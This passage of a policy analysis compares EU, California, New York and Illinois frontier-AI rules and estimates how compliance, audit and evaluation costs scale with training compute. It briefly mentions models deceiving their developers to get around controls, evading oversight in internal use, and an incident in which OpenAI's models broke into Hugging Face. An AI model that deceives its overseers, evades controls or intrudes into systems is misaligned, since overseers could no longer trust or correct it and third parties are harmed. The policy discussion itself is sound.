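The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs expected few companies to need these concessions. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They suggested the changes to the threshold and the contest procedure that Bengio, one of the chairs, has backed. They also suggested that the Commission clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most capable models. Otherwise, many companies could have to follow procedures meant for a handful of frontier developers.

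### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter probably doesn't apply yet to several signatories, such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Pleias, because they have nothing on Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold.

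Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list. Any of them that provides a systemic-risk model in the EU still has all four duties under *Article 55*, and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. According to GovAI, the code informs that assessment. A company that does not sign can therefore use a different method, but it should expect the Commission to compare that method with the code's. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office's first requests, sent in August 2026, included extra questions on Article 55 for systemic-risk providers.

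Once the EU publishes a harmonized standard (an official technical standard for meeting the Act), companies that comply with it will be legally presumed to have met the duties it covers. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Those models would include Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024.

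### One model from plan to release

Suppose a company that has signed the code plans its first systemic-risk model, with a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It wants to train the model from February 15 to the end of May and release it on September 1.

1. Before training, the company estimates the compute and notifies the Commission, say on February 1. It then has until March 1 to complete its safety framework, with risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier and a description of who is responsible for what. The AI Office must receive the full document within five business days of its completion.
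2. During training, the company runs quick tests at the points it chose in its framework. It protects the parameters, checks the training data for signs of tampering, and starts looking for outside evaluators. A public call for them could stay open for 20 business days.
3. From June to August, it carries out the full assessment. It works out how the model could cause each kind of harm, gives internal and outside evaluators at least 20 business days where that is appropriate, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the model with its risk tiers. If the risks are unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, which may delay the release.
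4. By September 1, it sends the AI Office the Model Report, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must send a shorter one without delay.
5. After release, the company monitors how people use the model, gives outside evaluators free access, and reports serious incidents. If this remains one of its most capable models, it normally updates the Model Report by March 1. It reviews its framework within a year of the release, and keeps the technical documentation for at least ten years.

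### The same company with ten times the compute

If the company uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train its next model, some compliance tasks would be no larger than before, and a few would be smaller. The company already has a framework, trained staff and a procedure for reporting incidents. The new model has to go through the same stages, with the same four main risks and the same deadlines, but the company can reuse any part of its earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

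The evaluations would take more computing power even if the new model were no more dangerous, because a larger model usually takes more operations to run. The number of quick tests could also rise. If the company tests the model each time training compute doubles, a tenfold increase adds three or four tests. If it tests after every 10^25 FLOP, the number rises from 3 to 30. The code allows either schedule if the company can justify it.

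Safety spending would rise most if the model reached a new risk tier. The company would then have to add stronger safeguards, show that they withstand attack, and probably protect the parameters against more capable thieves. It would also need to give its risk staff resources suited to the higher risk. A larger model is more likely to reach a new tier, but it won't always do so, as Grok 4's results suggest.

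The code therefore makes the cost of safety rise in steps. While a model stays within a tier, the elasticity of that cost to training compute could be close to zero, apart from the extra computing power for tests. When a model enters a new tier, the cost could jump by a far larger percentage than training compute. Companies define the tiers themselves, so a company that sets them far apart will face fewer of these jumps, unless the AI Office objects.

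## What American laws require of frontier developers

California's SB 53 gives developers more freedom than the EU's code does. It requires each large frontier developer to describe how it finds and handles severe dangers, and to follow that description. New York and Illinois copied most of this design in laws that take effect in January 2027.

### The duties in SB 53

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.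 Risks from information that is already public in much the same form don't count.

Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework. It must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

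Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report has seven items, including the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model trained with 10^28 operations, a hundred times the threshold, without publishing any assessment of its risks.

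Large frontier developers must also address the dangers of using their models internally, including the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight. They send a summary of any assessment of these dangers to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public can't request these summaries, because the law exempts them from the state's public records act.

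A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's parameters generally counts only if it leads to death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Harm is not required in one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

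The EU's code is broader here because it requires developers to report any serious cybersecurity breach. If the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did less than catastrophic damage, SB 53 would require OpenAI to report it only if its models had also deceived the company in this way.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

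The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large frontier developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

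An engineer who works on training speed and notices a danger can rely only on California's general whistleblower law. This matters because SB 53 provides for no inspections or audits, so the state depends heavily on employees to find out whether a company has done the safety work in its framework.

### Developers write their own rules

SB 53 requires companies to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose. But a large frontier developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework.

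Suppose one company promises in its framework to use 1 percent of each model's training compute for safety tests. If its next model uses ten times as much training compute, the company must also use ten times as much compute for tests, so the elasticity is 1. A second company promises six weeks of testing by a team of ten for every model, so its elasticity is roughly zero. Both companies comply with SB 53 as long as they keep their promises, so each company decides how much its testing must grow with training compute.

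Companies can also change their frameworks. If the first company decides that 1 percent is too expensive, it can cut the figure to 0.1 percent without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The publicity could still deter it, particularly if its competitors keep their promises or its own safety staff object.

SB 53 gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove numbers from frameworks, because precise promises are easier to break. A company that promises "appropriate testing" can cut its tests from six weeks to two with little legal risk, but not if it promised six weeks. Those numbers would make effort rise predictably with scale. Disclosure gives companies a reason to keep them if customers and the public prefer companies that make firm commitments.

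### What California's legislature dropped

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Newsom agreed that California needed safety protocols but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

SB 1047 would have required developers to create and implement a comprehensive safety and security protocol before they started training, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. At that point a developer knows how much compute it plans to use, but not what the model will be able to do, so the duty would have tied safety work fairly directly to planned compute. SB 53 requires a framework that covers theft of unreleased models, but it doesn't require any particular safety step before a training run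 starts.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The cost probably grows with the number of copies in use, since a model running in ten data centers takes more work to switch off than one running in a single cluster. In July 2025 the committee proposed that SB 53 at least require companies to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final law doesn't mention shutdown.

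Dropping SB 1047's ban on releasing or using models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm probably did more than any other removal to weaken the link between scale and effort. Such a ban sets no limit on the effort a developer might need. If a more capable model takes ten times as much work to make safe, the developer has to do that work or keep the model off the market. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a company could lawfully release a model it considered dangerous if its framework allowed this and it described the risk honestly. The July draft would have made such a company publish its reasons for going ahead, but the final law doesn't.

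Proposals to require outside audits failed twice. SB 1047 would have required audits of developers' risk assessments and safeguards. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but legislators had removed the requirement by September. The SB 53 audits would have checked whether companies followed their own protocols, so they would not have forced companies to promise more. But they would have made it harder for a company that had promised more testing on larger models to skip the extra tests.

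One of the smaller cuts to the bill makes it harder to measure whether safety effort is keeping up with model size. The July draft required companies to publish how much time outside evaluators had with each model before release and what restrictions the company placed on them. Anyone could then have checked whether evaluators got, say, three weeks with one model and six with a model ten times larger. The final law requires only a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved, which a company could provide without saying how many days they had.

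Legislators made other cuts to meet opponents' concerns, according to the September analysis. They made the assessments of internal use confidential, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also removed the attorney general's power to update, by regulation, which developers the law covers. SB 1047 would have gone further by creating a state board to oversee frontier models. The board might have demanded more from developers as models became more capable, without waiting for the legislature.

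### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely on which developers they cover and what a framework must contain.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
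| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck found the definitions of catastrophic risk identical and the framework duties largely the same. Neither law explicitly requires a developer to run any specific test. New York gives developers much less time to report an incident, and that time can start running once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

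New York also requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with its Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, but not the safety of its models. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the ownership or other details change. Registered companies also share the cost of running the program. Gluck describes no link between a company's share and its training compute.

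The department's power to write rules on how developers must carry out New York's law could matter more in the long run. California's officials mostly lack this power. The department might use it to demand more detail about the most capable models, but only within what the statute authorizes.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes furthest. It requires an annual audit, but only of large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit "a significant new obligation with no analog in California or New York law". The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft's summary of the law. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the report.

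Illinois requires large frontier developers to send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law also strengthens internal whistleblower reporting and stops local governments from regulating AI.

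Law firms describe the Illinois audit differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to safety audits of frontier models, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) refers to an audit of the developer's compliance. If a developer promised six weeks of testing, a compliance auditor would check only that it had spent the six weeks, while a safety auditor could conclude that six weeks was too little for such a capable model. Carahsoft's summary fits the compliance reading, since it describes the auditor's task as checking whether the developer has followed its own framework.

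If auditors check a company against its own framework, the cost of an audit depends partly on how much the company has promised. A framework with 40 specific commitments gives an auditor far more to check than one with five vague ones. Audits could therefore make ambitious frameworks more expensive, but they also make the promises more credible.

### Who will do the auditing

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency must set the criteria by January 1, 2028. An organization can charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Under the final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage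 such an organization or undergo an audit to operate in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary.

An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify models as safe, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it.

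A June 2026 version would have created a state commission to write two kinds of safety standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one reflecting emerging best practice (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). The commission would have had to review the standards at least once a year, which could have raised auditors' expectations as models improved. The final version has no commission, but the agency must still convene working groups to help identify standards.

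California's AB 1405 regulates auditors. The state must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors can offer or carry out covered audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. In Illinois, developers become subject to annual audits a year before California's registry has to open.

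Anthropic has proposed a much stronger kind of audit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June 2026 essay that every model above a compute threshold should have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails. Under the company's accompanying proposal, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and state publicly whether they disagreed with its estimates of risk. Such an evaluator could object that a developer's testing had not kept up with its models, even if the developer had followed its framework perfectly.

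### Federal access and attempts to override the states

The federal government has no general law like SB 53, but it has intervened directly with the most capable models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

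Losing its best models for nearly three weeks could easily cost a developer more than all its state paperwork, so it has a strong reason to satisfy federal officials. What would satisfy them is less clear. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Federal pressure probably increases with a model's capabilities, but a developer can't plan a safety budget around requirements it hasn't seen.

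The administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these actions is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

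Congress could override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have done so for three years. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

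On November 19, Trahan proposed a narrower version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Illinois could then probably keep its audits if the federal law required less. But Broadband Breakfast notes that someone would have to decide which law is "more protective", and that may be hard when one law has stricter audits and another has faster incident reports. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. The bill's sponsors are still rewriting it, and the state laws stand for now.

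### How the duties respond to larger models

Most of the paperwork the states require is due on a fixed schedule or with each model release. A large frontier developer must review one framework each year, run one whistleblower system, and keep its New York registration current. It must also submit summaries of internal risks to California, normally every three months, and undergo an audit in Illinois once a year. Transparency reports are the main duty that repeats with every model.

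Suppose a company releases four frontier models in 2028. If each document can serve all the states that require it, the company needs about ten: one framework, four transparency reports, four summaries of internal risks and one audit report. New York's registration adds another in some years. Releasing eight models instead would require four more transparency reports, but using a hundred times as much training compute for each of the four models would not change the number of documents.

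The work behind those documents may well grow, because more dangerous models need deeper testing and stronger safeguards, as they do under the EU's code. More capable models may also cause more incidents, and companies may give them riskier internal tasks, which would add to the quarterly summaries.

But the developer's framework determines how much of this extra work the law requires. The EU's code always requires a further risk tier, while SB 53 allows several tiers without requiring them. A company could set one threshold for biological weapons and one set of safeguards. Its costs would jump when a model first crossed the threshold, but it might not have to do anything more under its framework for a far more dangerous model two years later. In Illinois, an auditor could confirm that the company had fully followed this framework.

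## How the cost of compliance changes with model size

A developer files about the same number of documents for a model a hundred times larger, so any increase in compliance costs must come mostly from the work needed to produce them. Few public estimates of that cost exist, and the best-known ones come from people who wanted to change the law. The most detailed is from The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, which estimated compliance costs at several levels of training compute.

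### The Future Society's estimate

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. The draft would have required providers of foundation models (an earlier name for general-purpose models) to reduce foreseeable risks, test their models with independent experts, document them and run a quality management system. The Future Society tried to count only the work that the draft would have added to what developers already did. The final Act has different duties, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

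The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take five extra staff three months. Three were legal or operations staff on €200,000 a year and two were specialist testers on about €425,000 a year, so the three months would cost roughly €362,500. It also assumed that each tenfold increase in compute makes the work take one third longer, so the same team would need four months at 10^25 FLOP and five and a third months at 10^26.

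The Future Society estimated that a one-month external evaluation would cost about €92,000. It assumed that outside experts charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month, that the developer assigns the equivalent of one and a half staff to help them, and that the evaluator adds a flat €30,000 per evaluation. It put the chance that a model would fail and need a second evaluation at 10 percent for a model at 10^24 FLOP, 50 percent at 10^25 and 90 percent at 10^26. It also assumed that each evaluation at 10^26 would last three months and cost about €216,000.

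Documentation and quality management cost €360,000 whatever the size of the model.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,333 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €981,281 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1.99 billion |
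| Compliance as a share of the total | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

Compliance costs rise by 72 percent while compute rises a hundredfold. The cost elasticity, or the percentage rise in cost for each one percent rise in compute, is therefore:

ε = log(1,414,243 / 823,662) / log(100) ≈ 0.12

Only the upper half of this range lies above the EU's current threshold. Between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the elasticity is slightly higher, at 0.16, but compliance's share of the total still falls by about five sixths.

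The Future Society used these results to argue for stricter rules. It reasoned that if compliance costs so little, lawmakers could add requirements for models at 10^24 FLOP without slowing innovation. The organization had an interest in a low cost estimate, but several of its assumptions raise the estimate, such as paying everyone San Francisco salaries.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The elasticity of 0.12 follows from the growth rates that The Future Society chose. The Future Society argued that more capable models have more safety problems, and it considered its evaluation times consistent with observed practice. But it did not measure how evaluation times differ between small and large models, so the result isn't evidence that compliance costs rise slowly with model size.

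External evaluation accounts for just over half of the €591,000 increase in compliance costs between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. About €235,000 of that increase comes from assuming that evaluators need three months rather than one at 10^26 FLOP. The smooth growth in internal evaluation costs is also doubtful, since the EU code's risk tiers would probably make them rise in steps.

Suppose instead that all evaluation costs double with each tenfold rise in compute, while documentation and quality management stay at €360,000. Evaluation then costs €464,000 at 10^24 FLOP, €927,000 at 10^25 and €1.85 million at 10^26. The total at 10^26 is €2.2 million, and the elasticity rises to 0.21. The same calculation works for faster growth:

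| Growth in evaluation cost per tenfold rise in compute | Total compliance cost at 10^26 FLOP | Elasticity from 10^24 to 10^26 | Compliance share at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.5-fold (The Future Society's average) | €1.4 million | 0.12 | 0.07% |
| 2-fold | €2.2 million | 0.21 | 0.11% |
| 5-fold | €12 million | 0.58 | 0.6% |
| 7.6-fold | €27 million | 0.76 | 1.34% |
| 10-fold | €47 million | 0.88 | 2.3% |

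Doubling evaluation costs makes little difference to the share. To hold it at 1.34 percent, evaluation costs would have to grow 7.6-fold with each tenfold rise in compute. If internal evaluation grew at that rate, a model at 10^24 FLOP would occupy five people for three months, and one at 10^26 would occupy about 160 people for more than five months. A developer could afford this, but neither the draft nor the final Act clearly requires it.

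The break-even elasticity is 0.76 rather than 1 because The Future Society kept the developer's labor costs at €41 million for every model, so only the costs of chips, other hardware and energy rise in proportion to compute.

Compliance costs would also shrink relative to training costs over time. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. At an elasticity of 0.12 with respect to compute, the cost of compliance for the largest model would rise by about 21 percent a year. If evaluation costs doubled with each tenfold rise in compute, the cost of compliance would rise by about 41 percent a year. In both cases, its share of training costs would fall by more than half each year.

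The trend in compliance's share of total cost is more reliable than the share itself. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips because a developer has to raise that money before it can train, though the developer can use the same chips for many models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training at 10^25 FLOP in the tens of millions of euros, compared with The Future Society's €234 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives about $100 million for 10^26. At that cost, compliance would be about 1.5 percent of the total, roughly twenty times The Future Society's share. The elasticity would not change, since it depends only on compliance costs.

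That twentyfold gap may not matter for long. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for frontier models in late 2027, so The Future Society's €1.99 billion would be about right for the largest models, though for a different reason.

The Future Society also counted the full cost of a quality management system, about €330,000, for each model, although a company needs only one system. If a company released four models at 10^26 FLOP and paid for the system once, its average compliance cost per model would fall from €1.41 million to about €1.17 million. Companies that release many models therefore have an advantage that the published percentages don't reflect.

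### Estimates from language models

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed New York's RAISE bill in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), arguing that it would put compliance ahead of actual safety. He used leading language models to estimate, from the bill's text, how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The June 2025 version of the bill included third-party audits, which New York's current law does not include.

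These figures are per company and aren't broken down by model size, so they can't be used to calculate an elasticity. They are also surprisingly low. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in one of California's official cost estimates, the first year of compliance would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. Rinehart described the bill as covering models that cost at least $100 million to train, so compliance would cost at most about 0.3 percent as much as training one such model.

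The Future Society wanted stricter rules, yet its estimate is higher than Rinehart's. It expected a five-person team to spend about 2,600 hours evaluating a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and 4,600 hours on one trained with 10^26, not counting documentation. The two estimates cover different bills, so they don't confirm each other. But Rinehart's case against the RAISE bill depends much less on the number of hours than on his view that those hours would do little for safety.

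*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares language models' estimates with official ones, including one for a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden. The rule would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the reporting to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

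Rinehart told three language models to act as compliance officers at a covered company. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He concluded from this and two California privacy rules that official estimates were probably too low. For the federal rule, that conclusion depends heavily on Claude's estimate, since ChatGPT's was below the official figure and Grok's was only slightly above it. The official figure also depends on how many companies share the work. If there were five, each would spend 1,000 hours, close to Claude's estimate.

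Rinehart called all these estimates "heroic". A language model has no records of what it cost to comply with a new law, and several models can make the same mistake. But official estimates can also be wrong. Business groups told the Commerce Department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. It reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates and found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

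### Official figures

California's official analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), covered only the state's own spending, not developers' costs. As the bill stood in July 2025, the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff.

New York will pass its administrative costs on to large frontier developers. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the charge as a pro rata assessment. If New York spent $2 million a year and ten companies split the bill equally, each would pay $200,000. Under an equal split, a company would pay less if more companies registered, but training a larger model would not change its fee.

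The EU's code contains no cost estimate either. It says only that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The same article reports that Germany's statistical office put the cost of a high-risk system at about $600,000 to begin with and $100,000 a year afterward. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to €400,000, and of up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. People sometimes quote such figures as the price of the AI Act, but they mostly concern systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, which have their own rules. They say little about a general-purpose model at 10^26 FLOP. (The Future Society did borrow its figure for quality management from the Commission's estimate for high-risk systems.)

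### Audit prices

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated prices for different levels of scrutiny, which they called very uncertain:

| Type of audit | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| A few weeks to a few months on one system, with limited inside information | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Several months on systems and company practices, with staff interviews and internal records | $1 million or more |
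| Continuous access, with specialized technical checks | Several million dollars a year |

These prices depend on how deeply the auditor looks. A three-week audit of a model at 10^27 FLOP need not cost more than one at 10^25. But Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to move soon from the first type of audit to the second, and they hope even deeper audits will eventually be possible. If a company paid $450,000 for an audit at 10^25 FLOP and $5 million a year for continuous auditing at 10^27, the elasticity of its audit costs would be about 0.52, more than four times The Future Society's figure for compliance as a whole. Illinois has not required audits as deep as the second type.

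Auditing whether a company follows its own safety framework may also cost more if the company is complicated. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) write in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that reviewers usually charge for their time, so fees rise when the relevant information is scattered across many teams. The company must also pay for its managers' time, staff interviews and lawyers who check what the reviewer can see. Some of these costs don't depend on the scope of the review, which makes reviews relatively expensive for small companies.

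The company's willingness to share information matters too. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of questions it could ask and the computing power it used. More questions and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditor checked whether classifiers treated two groups equally. Access mattered most when the auditor tried to catch a developer passing off a model's response to one input as its response to another.

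An auditor with poor access can sometimes compensate by spending more on data and computing power. Goyal and colleagues did not test how this cost changes with the size of the audited model. Most of the models they audited were tiny, and they measured computing power by the size of the auditor's own analysis program.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. They worked from seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, their time would have cost $54,000. That figure was low because of the terms OpenAI set, and had little to do with the size of its models.

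### Computing power for evaluations

Neither The Future Society nor Rinehart included the computing power used for evaluations, which so far is small compared with that used for training. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public project spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Running every test eight times for a more reliable result would raise the cost to about $36,000 per model.

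This cost could easily grow faster than The Future Society's total. A hundredfold rise in training compute might come from ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. Each word fragment the larger model produced would then take about ten times as many operations. At a constant price of compute, the cost of the same tests would rise from $36,000 to about $360,000, an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to training compute. Larger models can also attempt longer tasks, and tests that involve retraining take more compute when the model has more parameters.

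Prices have partly followed this pattern. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of running benchmarks was rising because newer models are larger and reason for longer, even though the price of a given level of performance was falling. The average cost of running the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant, but some models cost thousands of dollars to test. A pass usually costs several hundred dollars for a frontier model, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), which proposes to save money by stopping a test once its result is predictable.

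Testing shortcuts save less computing power when the tests are for dangerous abilities. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing power needed for simple question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models correctly, but for agent benchmarks the reduction was only a factor of 2 to 3.5. A company that has to rule out that its model could help someone make a biological weapon needs more than a ranking, and it may take many attempts to bring out the model's full abilities.

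Even so, $360,000 would be a small part of the cost of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. A frontier developer would have to run far more tests, or far more attempts at each one, before the computing cost of evaluation became a noticeable share of its investment.

### Security and safeguards

The Future Society estimated the cost of finding dangers but not of fixing them. Its estimate has no separate amount for cybersecurity, which the draft Article 28b required. Rinehart's figures are in hours, so they don't measure what a company would spend on security equipment.

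Security could become one of the larger omitted costs, and it would probably also rise in steps. Much of the money would protect the whole company rather than a single model. Once a developer has secured its data centers against a capable group of thieves, it can train a model ten times larger in the same buildings without paying for that work again. Costs would jump if the new model attracted better-equipped thieves or needed more sites.

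The cost of safeguards such as filters depends on how much a model is used as well as how dangerous it is. A company has to run the filter on each request, so a small model with a billion daily requests could cost more to protect than a much larger one with a million. Building the filter and testing it against attackers could still cost more for the larger model if it had more dangerous knowledge.

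### Delayed release

Delaying a release may cost a developer more than any of the testing itself. Suppose one new model would bring in an extra $5 million a month and another an extra $500 million. Waiting four weeks for the EU code's 20 business days of evaluation would cost their developers roughly those amounts in sales, although both do the same tests. If revenue rose in proportion to training compute, the elasticity of this cost with respect to compute would be 1.

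The first developer would already lose more in sales than The Future Society's entire cost estimate for a model at 10^26 FLOP. This comparison applies only if the tests delay the release. Developers can do some of the testing during training, and some developers would have tested for just as long without a law. A company may also delay a release until it fixes problems that an outside reviewer finds, an option Homewood and colleagues discuss.

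Competition also affects the cost of compliance. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* describes a company that spends six months on safety testing and loses market share to a rival that spends three. A law that made both companies test for six months would remove much of that loss, though both would still earn their revenue later. The company could still lose market share to a rival the law didn't cover. Delay adds to the cost of compliance without funding any safety work, so the burden of a law could rise with model size while safety spending stayed flat.

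### Regulatory costs in larger companies

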